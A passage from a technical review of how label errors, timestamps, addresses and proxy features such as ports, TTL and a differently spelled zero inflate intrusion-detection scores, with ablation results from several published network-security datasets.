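| Address and time | 100% | 95% | 5 points |
| Address alone | 99% | 96% | 3 points |
| Behaviour | 95% | 100% | 5 points |

The gap is smaller for a classifier that uses only the address because the label errors partly offset each other. The classifier agrees with the wrong labels on the 40 empty connections, which inflates its measured accuracy by 4 percentage points. It agrees with the truth on the ten late guesses, where the labels are also wrong, and this lowers its measured accuracy by 1 point, leaving a gap of 3 points.

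The bound applies to accuracy, not to F1, which can change far more when attacks are rare. For the detector that uses address and time, F1 falls from 1.00 to 0.706, while accuracy falls by only five percentage points.

Engelen and colleagues' counts for CIC-IDS2017 show the same contrast. Their payload filter changed the labels of 9,103 of about 2.27 million flows, or 0.4%. If the filtered labels are correct, the relabelling can change any fixed detector's overall accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. But the filter changed two thirds of the labels in the Bot class, so accuracy on those flows alone can change by up to about 67 points.

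### Why a new network can cause a larger loss

On the first invented network, only 5% of the labels are wrong, so a detector with a measured accuracy of 100% has a true accuracy of at least 95%. On the second network, where every label is right, the same detector is 90% accurate. Label errors on the first network can therefore explain at most 5 points of the 10-point drop. The rest must come from a change in the traffic that affects the detector, and here the attacks came from a different address.

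Wrong training labels can still do harm indirectly. A classifier that learned to treat empty connections as attacks would raise many false alarms on a network where harmless programs often open them, though this loss also depends on that network differing from the training network.

Ben-David and colleagues give a broader bound that allows for such differences. A detector's error on a new network is at most the sum of:

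- its error on the old network;
- a distance between the two populations of traffic, from 0 if they are identical to 2 if they have nothing in common;
- the disagreement between the rules that define the correct label on each network.

In the invented example, a password guess is malicious on both networks, so the last term is zero. If the features describe only behaviour, and ordinary flows look alike on both networks, the traffic is also similar. The first network has 7% guesses, 4% empty connections and 89% ordinary flows, and the second has 10%, 0% and 90%, so the distance is 0.08. The behavioural detector made no errors on the first network, so it misclassifies at most 8% of flows on the second.

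If the features include the date and time of recording, no flow on the second network could have come from the first. The distance is then 2, and the bound guarantees nothing because an error rate can never exceed 1. The behavioural detector still works, though, because it ignores the time column.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) uses a bound with the same three parts and emphasises that the datasets' labelling rules must be close, as well as their traffic. If one dataset labels empty connections as attacks and another labels them benign, a detector trained on one can lose accuracy on the other even if the traffic is identical.

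### Label error, leakage and confounding

The invented example combines label error, leakage and confounding, which are easy to mix up because the address plays a part in each.

A label error is a record whose label does not match what happened in it, and the example has 50. Researchers often think of such errors as random noise, which usually hurts a classifier. Arp and colleagues randomly flipped 9.7% of the labels in a training set of Android apps, which lowered a malware detector's F1 score from 0.95 to 0.73. A program that searches for doubtful labels then found 84% of the flipped ones, and cleaning the data raised the F1 score to 0.93.

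When a rule labels traffic by address and time, those two columns perfectly predict the rule's errors. A classifier with those columns learns the wrong labels as easily as the right ones, so the errors do not lower its score. A cleaning program that looked for mismatches between the classifier's predictions and the labels would find none.

Leakage occurs when the features or the data split give away the label through information that would be absent in real use. The address and time columns leak the label because the script calculated it from them. A security team has no attack schedule to match new traffic against, so in real use these columns no longer determine the label. Leakage is also common outside network security. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 329 papers.

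Confounding comes from the experiment itself. Every password guess in the first network came from machine A, so the effect of guessing cannot be separated in the data from the effect of being machine A. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) gives a medical example in which a feature of brain structure may seem important for predicting Parkinson's disease when the association is due to age.

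The same work notes that confounding may not matter if the only goal is prediction. Wang and colleagues likewise argue that addresses can be useful on a network that rarely changes. A company that wants to block one known attacker has good reason to use that attacker's address. But the score is misleading when researchers present it as evidence that the detector will recognise password guessing from any address.

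Better labels do not remove confounding. Suppose the researchers repeat the first experiment, make sure that each of machine A's 110 connections carries a password guess, and check the content of all 1,000 flows so that every label is right. The detector that uses only the address now scores an F1 of 1.00, up from 0.952, because every connection from machine A is now labelled as an attack. The behavioural detector also scores 1.00, so the test does not distinguish between the two, even though the address-based detector would still score 0 on the second network.

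Changing the experiment can make the address a less reliable shortcut. If machine A also sent 110 of the 890 ordinary flows, the address-based detector would flag 220 flows, half of them correctly, for an F1 of 0.667. Using several attacking machines would weaken the shortcut further. The attack tool can also be a confounder. Engelen and colleagues warn that a detector trained on one configuration of a tool may not recognise another, and they recommend combining several tools and settings for each attack.

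The dataset in *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (Alboushy, Jafar and colleagues, 2026) has this kind of confounding. It contains 46,454 events from attacks and scripted shopping on a deliberately vulnerable web shop, gathered with Wazuh, a program that collects and analyses security logs. The team gave each class of attack its own source address and labelled events by address and time.

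Alboushy and colleagues did not include the IP address among their features, but 12 of the features summarise up to 30 earlier events from the same address, such as how many requests the server refused. On a random split, their best model had a macro-F1 of 0.967 for separating attacks from normal events. They acknowledge that the design cannot show whether the models learned how attack campaigns behave or learned to recognise individual machines. They call their scores an upper bound on how well the system would do elsewhere.

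They name a standard remedy, testing on an address or tool that was absent from training. They cannot do this with their data because each class has only one address, and leaving it out would leave no examples of that class to learn from. Checking the content of every event would not solve this problem.

### Why decision trees can learn several attack windows

Whether a classifier can use the time shortcut also depends on the kind of rule it can represent. A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold and follows a branch based on the result. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and raises an alarm if the total is high enough.

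Suppose, in another invented case, that a recording runs from 9:00 to 17:00 with 100 flows an hour. All the flows from 10:00 to 11:00 and from 14:00 to 15:00 are attacks, and the rest are benign. A tree can separate them with four thresholds:

| Start time | Tree's verdict |
|---|---|
| Before 10:00 | Benign |
| 10:00 to 11:00 | Attack |
| 11:00 to 14:00 | Benign |
| 14:00 to 15:00 | Attack |
| After 15:00 | Benign |

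It classifies all 800 flows correctly. A linear model that has only the time can't, because its total either rises all day or falls all day and so crosses the alarm threshold at most once. It can flag everything before some moment or everything after it. It classifies at most 600 flows correctly, the same as a program that never raises an alarm. It couldn't isolate even a single window in the middle of the day, because that would require crossing the threshold twice.

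Roy and Minu describe the difference with two formulas, given here in slightly simplified notation. Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 if it is not:

- Collection of trees: f(x, t) = Σₖ wₖ × [startₖ ≤ t ≤ endₖ] × [x meets the conditions for window k]
- Linear model: f(x, t) = w·x + wₜt + b

Here x is a flow's behaviour and t is its time. In the first formula, each window k has its own weight and conditions on behaviour. In the second, time has a single weight, wₜ, for the whole recording.

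This matters in CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, where the team first recorded 849,395 benign flows with no attacks, then recorded each kind of attack in a separate period over the following days. Most of the benign flows come from those later days, either mixed with attacks or in separate recordings. A decision tree can use time to identify the benign traffic outside the attack periods, then use behaviour to classify the flows within each period. Roy and Minu found that adding timestamps raised the scores of two tree-based classifiers but not that of a linear one.

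The tree's thresholds are useless on another day. If the features include the full date and time, every flow from the following week starts after the last threshold, so the tree in the example would classify them all as benign.

Linear models can still learn other shortcuts. If the data have a yes-or-no column for each address, a single large weight can flag everything from one machine. In the first invented example, a linear model could reproduce the labels exactly. A large positive weight for machine A and a small negative weight for time would flag that machine's flows during the window but not the ten late guesses. A linear model could also learn separate attack windows if researchers gave it a column for each hour.

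These differences complicate comparisons between classifiers, because a more flexible model may score higher by making better use of a shortcut. In the Wazuh study, adding the features about earlier events raised four tree-based classifiers' macro-F1 for separating attacks from normal events by 0.24 to 0.26. Logistic regression, a linear model, gained only 0.03. Alboushy and colleagues think the trees made better use of combinations of features. That may be right, but trees would also be better at picking out the range of values typical of each machine.

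Kapoor and Narayanan found a clear case of this kind of leakage in research on predicting civil wars. Several papers had claimed that complex models were much better than logistic regression, which is decades old. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage, the complex models did not do substantively better in any of those papers.

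## How much of a reported score comes from addresses and timestamps?

Researchers can measure how much a classifier relies on a feature through ablation, which means removing the feature, retraining the classifier and comparing the scores. In published ablations, removing addresses or timestamps has lowered the score by anything from nothing to nearly all of it, depending on the dataset, the attack, the classifier and which other features remain.

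### Four feature sets on one dataset

Roy and Minu ran a large ablation on all of CyberFlowIoT-GICAP. Besides the early benign recording, the dataset has 126 captures, of which 108 mix attacks with benign traffic and 18 contain only benign traffic.

The dataset's seven attack classes were each recorded in a separate period, so a model could use a flow's timestamp to predict its label. It could also use the address, because outside the man-in-the-middle class, one machine (192.168.8.120) sent 99.50% of the 680,865 attack flows.

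Roy and Minu compared four sets of features:

- The full set has 75 features. There are 55 that describe behaviour (such as packet sizes and the gaps between packets), 12 protocol and application fields, two ports, and six host identifiers, which include IP and hardware addresses.
- The second set leaves out the six host identifiers.
- The third contains only the 55 behavioural features.
- The fourth adds six timestamps to the behavioural features.

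The "full" set has no timestamps, so no classifier in the study had both addresses and dates.

They trained four classifiers on each set: a random forest, a neural network, a linear model and LightGBM, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They held out 20% of the captures in each attack class for testing, keeping each capture whole, and repeated this with three random choices of captures. The early benign recording has no capture number, so they split its flows 80/20 separately.

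These are the average macro-F1 scores, in per cent, with the standard deviation over the three splits:

| Classifier | Full set | Without host identifiers | Behaviour only | Behaviour and timestamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 88.36 ± 6.42 | 88.07 ± 6.50 | 92.58 ± 8.18 | 99.28 ± 0.42 |
| Random forest | 89.11 ± 6.49 | 89.09 ± 6.48 | 92.59 ± 8.18 | 97.37 ± 1.17 |
| Neural network | 88.66 ± 6.42 | 88.65 ± 6.43 | 92.55 ± 8.18 | 84.07 ± 13.03 |
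| Linear model | 89.86 ± 6.42 | 89.33 ± 6.45 | 90.62 ± 7.00 | 90.62 ± 7.00 |

### What the timestamps added

Timestamps raised LightGBM's macro-F1 by 6.70 points and the random forest's by 4.78. They made no difference to the linear model, which cannot isolate several separate periods.

The 6.70-point gain from timestamps is real, though smaller than the standard deviation of 8.18 points in the scores without them, and most of it comes from one choice of captures. No score can exceed 100%, so three scores with an average of 92.58% and that standard deviation must include one between 81% and 84% and two above 93%. By the same reasoning, all three scores with timestamps must have been at least 98.6%. If each feature set was tested on the same three splits, as the design implies, timestamps added at least 14 points on the worst split and an average of less than three points on the other two.

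Much of the improvement was in ARP spoofing, the man-in-the-middle attack. The attacker sends false address announcements so that other machines' messages pass through the attacker's machine. Most of the flows with this label are therefore ordinary traffic that was rerouted. Thirty victim devices sent 62.77% of these flows, and the hub that collects the devices' data sent 36.96%. Little in a single flow shows that it was rerouted. With behavioural features alone, LightGBM detected 35.66% of these flows, and the other three classifiers did about the same.

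With timestamps, LightGBM found 99.50%. In the eight captures of this attack, 86.08% of flows have the attack label, so a rule that flagged every flow from that period would be right about six times out of seven. With the same timestamps, the random forest found only 47.59% and the neural network 65.72%, so a classifier may not learn a shortcut even when the data contains one.

The neural network's overall score fell from 92.55% to 84.07%. Roy and Minu trace this to denial-of-service attacks, where its recall fell from 99.89% to an average of 72.52% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 47.57 points. That average and standard deviation are possible only if two runs detected nearly every attack and the third detected about 18%. The drop in recall therefore came from one failed run rather than a consistent effect of the timestamps, and the reason for the failure is unclear.

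### Why removing the addresses changed so little

Removing the host identifiers lowered LightGBM's macro-F1 by only 0.29 points, from 88.36% to 88.07%, even though one machine sent almost all the attacks in six of the seven classes. No other classifier lost more than 0.53 points.

The recall for each attack suggests why. These figures are for LightGBM with behavioural features only:

| Attack | Captures | Attack flows | Recall |
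|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 43 | 593,576 | 99.94% |
| ARP spoofing | 8 | 61,042 | 35.66% |
| Port scanning (Nmap) | 30 | 51,155 | 99.92% |
| SQL injection | 6 | 33,814 | 99.97% |
| DNS beaconing | 22 | 1,611 | 0% |
| Injection into MQTT, an IoT messaging protocol | 11 | 486 | 88.56% |
| Password guessing | 6 | 223 | 92.75% |

The attacker's address would identify the floods, scans and SQL injections very well, but LightGBM already detected more than 99.9% of them without it. Detection of ARP spoofing could have improved much more, but those flows come from ordinary devices that also send benign traffic, so their addresses don't reliably separate the two. The remaining classes are too small to change the overall score.

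An ablation measures only the loss that the remaining features cannot make up for. The small drop therefore does not prove that LightGBM made no use of the addresses. It may have relied on them heavily when they were available, and on other features that identified the same flows once they were removed.

The full feature set also did worse than behavioural features alone, by 4.22 points for LightGBM. Roy and Minu conclude that ports and protocol fields led the classifiers to learn details of the testbed that did not carry over to new captures. This is plausible, and all four classifiers did worse with the full set, but they shared the same three splits, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The differences are also smaller than the standard deviations, and without the scores for each split, we can't tell whether behavioural features alone did better on all three.

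Of the attacks in the study, DNS beaconing is the one the classifiers are most likely to have recognised by address. In this attack, an infected machine contacts its controller through occasional DNS requests that look much like ordinary ones. LightGBM, the random forest and the neural network each found 27.78% of the beacons when given the full feature set, but none when given only behavioural features. Roy and Minu say the classifiers had memorised the attacker's address.

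The comparison does not isolate the effect of the address, because the behavioural set also lacks the ports and protocol fields. The second feature set, which drops only the host identifiers, could settle the question, but its recall for DNS beacons is not reported. The number of test flows may also have been tiny. Recalls of 25%, 25% and 33.3% would give the reported average and standard deviation (4.81 points), and such simple fractions often come from a handful of examples.

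### Random splits and held-out captures

Roy and Minu also tested LightGBM on a random 80/20 split, which puts flows from the same capture into both the training and the test data. All figures are percentages:

| Features | Macro-F1, captures held out | Macro-F1, random split | Attack recall, captures held out | Attack recall, random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 88.36 | 87.99 | 80.60 | 93.49 |
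| Without host identifiers | 88.07 | 88.00 | 79.65 | 93.65 |
| Behaviour only | 92.58 | 88.65 | 89.25 | 94.45 |
| Behaviour and timestamps | 99.28 | 99.57 | 99.86 | 99.42 |

They report that random splitting inflated attack recall by up to 14 points, but macro-F1 fell slightly for the first two sets and by 3.93 points for behaviour alone. In that last case, LightGBM found more of the attacks but also raised many more false alarms, so precision dropped from 86.78% to 73.44%.

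Even the rise in recall may have little to do with leakage. A random split keeps the dataset's mix of attacks, in which ARP spoofing makes up 8.2%. Held-out captures can have a very different mix, and a test set with more ARP spoofing gives a lower overall recall even if the classifier detects each type of attack as well as it did under the random split.

With the behavioural features, the difference in attack mix can account for the whole 5-point rise in recall. If LightGBM's recall for each attack on the held-out captures is applied to the dataset's own mix of attacks, it misses about 39,300 ARP-spoofing flows, all 1,611 DNS beacons and about 480 other flows, or roughly 41,400 of 741,907. That gives an overall recall of 94.4%, almost exactly its score on the random split. We can't tell whether the difference in mix also accounts for the rises of 13 and 14 points, because that would require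 the recall for every attack with those two feature sets.

Kostas, Just and Lones (2024), in *Individual Packet Features are a Risk to Model Generalisation*, give more direct evidence that mixing sessions can inflate a score. They used IoT-NID, a dataset with several separate sessions of each attack, and trained decision trees on one identifying feature at a time. Most of these features separated attacks from benign traffic better when they pooled two sessions and split the packets at random into training and test sets than when they trained on the first session and tested on the second. But the destination port worked well both ways for HTTP floods and for password guessing over Telnet, an old remote-login protocol.

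Holding out captures did not remove the time shortcut in CyberFlowIoT-GICAP. LightGBM with timestamps scored 99.28% on held-out captures and 99.57% on the random split. All the captures of one attack fall within the same period, so a model can learn the attack's dates from the training captures and use them to recognise it in the test captures.

### A drift detector that used the date

Flood and colleagues found a more extreme case in CADE, a neural network that detects concept drift, meaning traffic unlike anything in its training data. Its developers had tested it on one day of benign traffic and three attacks from CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They trained it on the benign traffic and two of the attacks, then checked whether it recognised the third as new.

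The developers left the Timestamp column in the data. Each attack in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 occupies a short period, so a flow from the third attack has a date and time that were not in the network's training data. The flow would therefore look new even if its behaviour were ordinary.

Flood and colleagues repeated the test with and without Timestamp, on the original dataset and on the corrected Liu release. These are the F1 scores:

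| Unseen attack | Original, with Timestamp | Original, without | Corrected, with Timestamp | Corrected, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH password guessing | 0.8687 | 0.1214 | 0.4968 | 0.0 |
| DoS Hulk | 0.9997 | 0.7614 | 0.9988 | 0.9987 |
| Infiltration | 0.9999 | 0.0537 | 0.9929 | 0.9964 |

On the original data, the timestamp accounted for nearly all of the Infiltration score, most of the SSH guessing score, and about a quarter of the Hulk score.

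On the corrected data, scores for Hulk and Infiltration stayed above 0.99 with or without the timestamp, although Flood and colleagues describe performance as "severely degraded for all but the original setup". Only SSH guessing did badly, and the corrections alone had already lowered its score by 0.37 before the timestamp was removed.

The label errors in the original Infiltration class may explain its recovery. Only the date could reliably separate the mislabelled flows, and once the labels were corrected, behaviour may have been enough to identify the class. The release also changed the features, so the experiment cannot show which correction mattered. On the original data alone, CADE would seem unable to recognise Infiltration by its behaviour, so an ablation on faulty data can exaggerate how much a detector needs the timestamp.

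Flood and colleagues consider time a reasonable feature in UGR'16, where traffic follows regular cycles. They object to using it in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, where it mostly reveals when the dataset's creators ran each attack.

### Other tests of timestamps

Vela and Pellicer (2026), in *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found the time shortcut by accident while training a collection of decision trees on Kitsune, a dataset that joins recordings from separate sessions, one for each type of attack. Using only ports, IP addresses and timestamps, the trees reached a macro-F1 of 0.984. When Vela and Pellicer analysed how much each feature contributed to the predictions, the timestamp ranked first. Without it, the score fell to 0.662.

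They regard 0.662 as a fair measure of how well the classifier recognises traffic patterns. That seems generous, because without the timestamp the classifier had only ports and addresses, and no information about the size or pace of the traffic. Its remaining success could come from another shortcut.

Vela and Pellicer also checked UNSW-NB15, which has timestamps too, and report that it did not have the same problem. They give no scores for it. A timestamp is a strong shortcut only if attacks and benign traffic come from different periods, so the effect should vary between datasets.

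In *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection*, Chakravorty and Elsayed (2026) removed features in steps from DS2OS, a dataset of messages between IoT services. Its addresses identify services, so they are only loosely comparable to IP addresses. With all 12 features, a tree-based classifier had an F1 of 0.999 for attacks. Removing the timestamp lowered the F1 to 0.90, and removing the address and identifier columns as well lowered it to the low 0.8s.

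A simple lookup test determined the order in which features were removed. For each value of a feature, the test predicts the most common label among the rows with that value, and the timestamp scored 0.9999 out of 1. That score is weaker evidence than it looks, because if every row had a different timestamp, the lookup would be right every time, even if the times were random. The drop from 0.999 to 0.90 is better evidence, since the classifier had to make predictions about rows outside its training data.

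With a separate set of five behavioural features, the same kind of classifier had an F1 of only 0.59. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each row by the most similar training rows, scored 0.837 on the same five features, so they held useful information that the trees had failed to use. Lost shortcuts therefore explain at most part of the fall from 0.999 to 0.59.

*Time-Robust Evaluation for Multi-Dataset Intrusion Detection Reveals Temporal Shortcuts and Strong Baselines* (McCleary, 2026), a master's thesis at Louisiana State University, examines the problem in seven public datasets. Its benchmark, TRACER, converts them to a common format with one list of attack names and groups the traffic into short windows for the classifier to label.

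A record's timestamp can reveal whether an attack was scheduled at that moment. When datasets are pooled, the date can also reveal which dataset the record came from, and so which attacks and labelling habits to expect. A random split of the pooled data leaves both clues in place.

McCleary neutralised clock time with three controls, which in their usual meanings work as follows:

- Timestamp rebasing restarts the clock. If a window begins at 14:09:31, that moment becomes zero, and a packet 2.7 seconds later has the time 2.7. The gaps between events survive, but the date and hour do not.
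- A circular shift moves all the times in a recording by the same amount and wraps any that run past the end back to the beginning. The spacing stays almost the same, but an attack that took place at 10:00 might now appear at 16:00.
- Schedule-token masking hides inputs that encode a position in the schedule, such as the hour or the day of the week.

Rebasing or shifting timestamps preserves the intervals between events, so a detector can still use them as evidence. For example, a program that contacts its controller every 60 seconds still shows 60-second intervals after either change. Deleting the time column may remove this evidence.

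Together, the controls lowered macro-F1 by 0.31 to 0.48 in sequence models, which are neural networks that process events in order. They also changed which of these models scored highest. Under the controls it was Mamba, with a macro-F1 of 0.594, so its score with the clock available must have been at least 0.90. XGBoost, a tree-based classifier that uses summary features of each window, scored higher than Mamba under the controls, at 0.761.

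These losses are far larger than the 6.70 points (0.067) that timestamps added to LightGBM's score on CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, but the tasks are not comparable. TRACER's task is to identify the type of attack across seven datasets. Roy and Minu tested only whether a flow was an attack, and most of their attacks were floods, which are recognisable from their behaviour.

### Testing the source address on its own

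Ablation studies usually remove the source and destination IP addresses together, often along with ports or hardware addresses. *A Case Study on Using Deep Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (Fernández and Xu, 2019) trained a neural network on CIC-IDS2017 with and without both IP addresses. Without them, recall fell from 99.93% to 96.77%, and the share of benign flows flagged as attacks rose from 0.03% to 0.52%.

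Both versions score very well, but the one without addresses makes far more errors. At those rates, across the whole dataset, removing the addresses would increase missed attack flows from about 390 to about 18,000 and false alarms from roughly 700 to 11,800. Removing them reduced performance considerably more on ISCX 2012, an older dataset where attacks are rarer.

Fernández and Xu also tried keeping only the first three of the four numbers in each address, and the model did about as well as with the full address. In CIC-IDS2017, those three numbers are enough to distinguish the office machines from the firewall, whose address most of the attacks appear to come from, so the model can still use the address as a shortcut. Fernández and Xu instead took the result as good news for companies whose machines change addresses within the same network.

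Graph neural networks, which represent each machine as a point and each connection as a line, have another way to learn to identify the attacker. *Are TGNN-Based Intrusion Detection Results Trustworthy?* (2026), an audit of five datasets, found that such models often recognise particular attackers' addresses, but it does not report scores with and without those addresses.

Experiments that remove only the source address are rare. Abaimov (2021), in *Towards a Privacy-preserving Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection in Data Distribution Services*, ran one on a testbed of three virtual machines that exchanged data through DDS, a standard industrial devices use to publish and subscribe to data. One machine launched all the attacks, and a script labelled sessions by looking for that machine's address.

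Abaimov trained a single neural network on all three kinds of attack and also a group of three networks, each specialising in one. The group raised an alarm if any of its members did. This is the share of attacks that each found:

| Addresses available | Single network | Group of three |
|---|---|---|
| Source and destination | 99.90% | 100% |
| Source only | 53.68% | 82.86% |
| Destination only | 92.71% | 81.36% |
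| Neither | 37.54% | 59.73% |

The group's score fell by 17 to 19 points when either address was removed, and by 40 when both were. The single network seems to have relied much more on the destination address, but it raised false alarms on 13% of benign sessions when it had only that address and on under 1% when it had only the source. Abaimov's discussion also contradicts the table headings about which address had been removed, so the experiment is not good evidence that one address matters more than the other.

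The loss also depended on the attack. Without addresses, the specialised networks still found 90.10% of denial-of-service sessions but only 4.60% of sessions from a "malicious subscriber", a program that reads data without authorisation. Such a program behaves much like a legitimate subscriber, so almost nothing except its address distinguished it.

Abaimov also ran a test that avoids a weakness of ablation, which is that a retrained network can rely on other features instead. Abaimov left the addresses in the data but swapped those of the attacking machine and a legitimate publisher in the test set. Nothing else about the traffic changed. The network labelled the attacks as genuine and the genuine traffic as malicious.

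## Does removing the address and time columns solve the problem?

Many researchers routinely delete the address and timestamp columns. This removes the values that the labelling script used, but the same information can survive in proxy features, which reveal the address, time or source file indirectly. In most testbeds each machine keeps one role throughout, so anything that differs between machines, such as the operating system or the attack tool, can help a classifier pick out the attacker.

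### Ports

Researchers who delete IP addresses often keep the destination port because it shows which service an attack targets. To measure how well the port alone separates attacks from benign traffic, D’hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2022), in *Establishing the Contaminating Effect of Metadata Feature Inclusion*, removed every other feature from ten datasets. NSL-KDD has no port column, so they used the service name instead. They merged all attacks into one class and kept equal numbers of attack and benign flows, so that guessing would be right half the time. They then trained a ten-tree random forest on 80% of the flows and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times.

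| Dataset | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CIDDS-002 | 96.3% | 93.7% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 91.8% | 99.1% |
| CIC-DDoS2019 | 91.7% | 92.5% |
| NSL-KDD | 90.0% | 90.1% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 89.7% | 93.3% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 75.7% | 82.3% |
| CIC-DoS2017 | 71.6% | 100% |
| CIDDS-001 | 71.2% | 81.4% |
| CTU-13 | 70.6% | 90.0% |
| ISCX 2012 | 66.3% | 34.0% |

D'hooge and colleagues summarise the range as 70 to 100%, but a few results fall below it, including ISCX 2012 as a whole and the infiltration attacks in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 (55.2% and 63.7%). Password guessing in the same dataset reached 100%.

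The port distinguishes attacks from normal traffic best when attacks and simulated users contact different services. The attacks in CIDDS-002 are all port scans, which try many ports, while its simulated users keep to a few. The port is much less useful for detecting floods against web servers, because the simulated users browse the web too. In ISCX 2012, nearly all the DDoS flows went to port 80, and classifying by port alone was only 57.9% accurate on that attack.

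Equal class sizes also make the port look more useful for detection than it is. The forest wrongly flagged 15.4% of the benign flows left over from CIC-IDS2017 as attacks. If its error rates held for the dataset's original mix of traffic, about 61% of its alarms would be correct. The port alone therefore can't explain a published score of 99%, though it helps a classifier a lot.

The source port can be a proxy too. A client's operating system normally picks it without regard to what the connection is for, but the range it picks from depends on the system. D'hooge and colleagues found a range of 32768 to 60999 on a Linux computer and 1025 to 65535 on a Windows one. If every attacker ran Linux and every victim ran Windows, a source port of 20000 would show that a flow came from a victim. Using the source port alone, D'hooge and colleagues obtained accuracies from 60% to over 90%.

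### Time-to-live

Every packet carries a time-to-live (TTL) value, a counter that each router lowers by one so that a lost packet can't circulate forever. Linux usually starts the counter at 64 and Windows at 128. A value of 126 therefore suggests a Windows machine two routers away.

Flood and colleagues separated attacks from benign traffic in UNSW-NB15 with 98% accuracy using only TTL and protocol. In the Exploits class, for example, the attacked machines ran a different mix of operating systems from those that received benign traffic. The balance of TCP and UDP also differed between attacks and benign traffic.

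They then tested how easily someone could exploit this. In the feature table, they changed the protocol of every attack flow to UDP, adjusted the matching timing field, and set the TTL to values typical of benign traffic. Every detector they tried, including several neural networks and a decision tree, classified every altered attack as benign. AJSMA, a published method that uses a neural network's internals to choose its changes, evaded the decision tree only 16.6% of the time. The altered rows may not describe working attacks, since many attacks need TCP, but the rules for testing AJSMA also allowed conversion to UDP.

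The 1999 DARPA data have a similar flaw. MIT Lincoln Laboratory recorded them on a simulated network for an evaluation sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Two of the three training weeks contain no attacks, and the two test weeks contain 201 attacks.

Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, report that many hostile packets had a TTL one lower than the background traffic's. They believe that different physical machines generated the two kinds of traffic, even when the packets carried the same IP address. If so, TTL distinguished machines that shared an IP address.

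To show how much such artefacts could help, Mahoney and Chan built a detector deliberately too simple to work. It read one byte in the first packet of each incoming connection. During an attack-free week it recorded the values that byte took, and afterwards it raised an alarm at any new value, at most once a minute. They tested it on the 177 attacks visible in traffic recorded inside the network, first using the original data and then with real traffic from a university server mixed in.

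| Byte examined | Attacks found, original | False alarms, original | Attacks found, mixed | False alarms, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTL | 24 | 4 | 5 | 43 |
| Third byte of the source address | 79 | 43 | 0 | 0 |

Finding 79 attacks, or 45%, would have put this detector among the best in the 1999 evaluation, where the top four systems found 40 to 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect. A new TTL value stood out because the simulated background traffic had only nine different values, whereas the real traffic had 177.

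### One web page and one window size

Packet sizes depend on what the attacker happened to request as well as on the attacker's behaviour. Flood and colleagues found that every denial-of-service attack in CIC-IDS2017 targeted the Apache web server's default page. Setting aside errors in how the flows were built, the server sent back within 1% of 11,595 bytes in 97% of these flows. No benign flow had that total. A classifier could therefore appear to recognise these attacks when it had only learned the size of one web page.

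This makes it hard to show that a complicated detector is worth its complexity. LUCID, the neural network for DDoS detection described earlier, takes ten features from each of a connection's first packets, or 100 numbers for ten packets. Flood and colleagues compared it with a random forest that used only three features: total TCP size, total packet size and duration. Both had an F1 of 0.997. LUCID may still do better on more varied traffic, but testing that would require a different dataset.

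Flood and colleagues showed how a dataset maker could provide some of that variety. They generated floods under 60 combinations of page size and network speed, with pages of 1 to 10 megabytes. In the original Hulk class, 98% of the flow pairs they sampled from the most uniform group were nearly identical, compared with 62% in the new data.

The initial window size is less obviously tied to the testbed. It is the amount of data a machine reports it can receive when a connection opens, and it depends largely on the operating system and its settings. A random forest using only this feature identified the Hulk attack almost perfectly in CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The forest classified no Hulk flows correctly in CIC-IDS2017, which contains the same attack and the same feature, so the window size in the 2018 dataset did not reflect how Hulk works.

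Later window sizes also change with the state of the network. Wang and colleagues compared traffic from the same applications on a stable, fast connection and on a slow one that lost packets. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they match, was 2.36 for window size and 0.06 for the length of the TCP data.

### A zero written in two ways

The strongest proxy reported so far is unrelated to the network. *Provenance, Not Behaviour* (Galal, 2026) found it in Edge-IIoTset, a dataset whose makers supply a recipe for preparing the data. The recipe deletes 15 columns of identifiers and packet contents, including those usually suspected of revealing the label. It then converts seven other columns into categories, with a separate yes-or-no column for each value.

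Many packets lack the fields that these columns describe. A web request, for instance, has no MQTT topic, the name under which a sensor publishes its readings. The dataset's makers filled such gaps with a zero, but they processed normal and attack recordings separately. The normal files contain "0" and the attack files contain "0.0", which the recipe turns into different categories even though they mean the same thing.

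These are all the values in the MQTT topic column of the smaller of the two prepared files:

| Value | Normal rows | Attack rows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23,055 | 0 |
| 0.0 | 0 | 133,499 |
| Temperature_and_Humidity | 1,246 | 0 |

A classifier that checks for "0.0" labels all 157,800 rows correctly. Three other columns, two for MQTT and one for the length of DNS names, can each predict the label perfectly. All four columns do the same in the larger file of 2,219,201 rows.

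The labels were correct, so checking every packet against its label would not have revealed the leak, which arose when scripts turned the recordings into tables. The leak is also easy to miss because software that reads the columns as numbers shows the same zero in both files. Other common ways of encoding categories don't remove the leak, because they keep the two spellings of zero separate. Galal tried three and found the same perfect accuracy with each.

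Galal compared the original recipe with a corrected one that writes every missing value in the same way. Each score is an average over 15 random splits:

| Classifier | Macro-F1, original recipe | Macro-F1, corrected recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 1.0000 | 0.9503 |
| Random forest | 1.0000 | 0.9343 |
| Decision tree | 1.0000 | 0.9271 |
| Small neural network | 0.99996 | 0.7858 |
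| Logistic regression | 1.0000 | 0.7567 |
| Naive Bayes | 1.0000 | 0.6995 |

Naive Bayes assumes features are independent within each class, so it is poorly suited to detecting attacks that show up only in combinations of features. Its perfect score therefore suggested that a single feature revealed the label.

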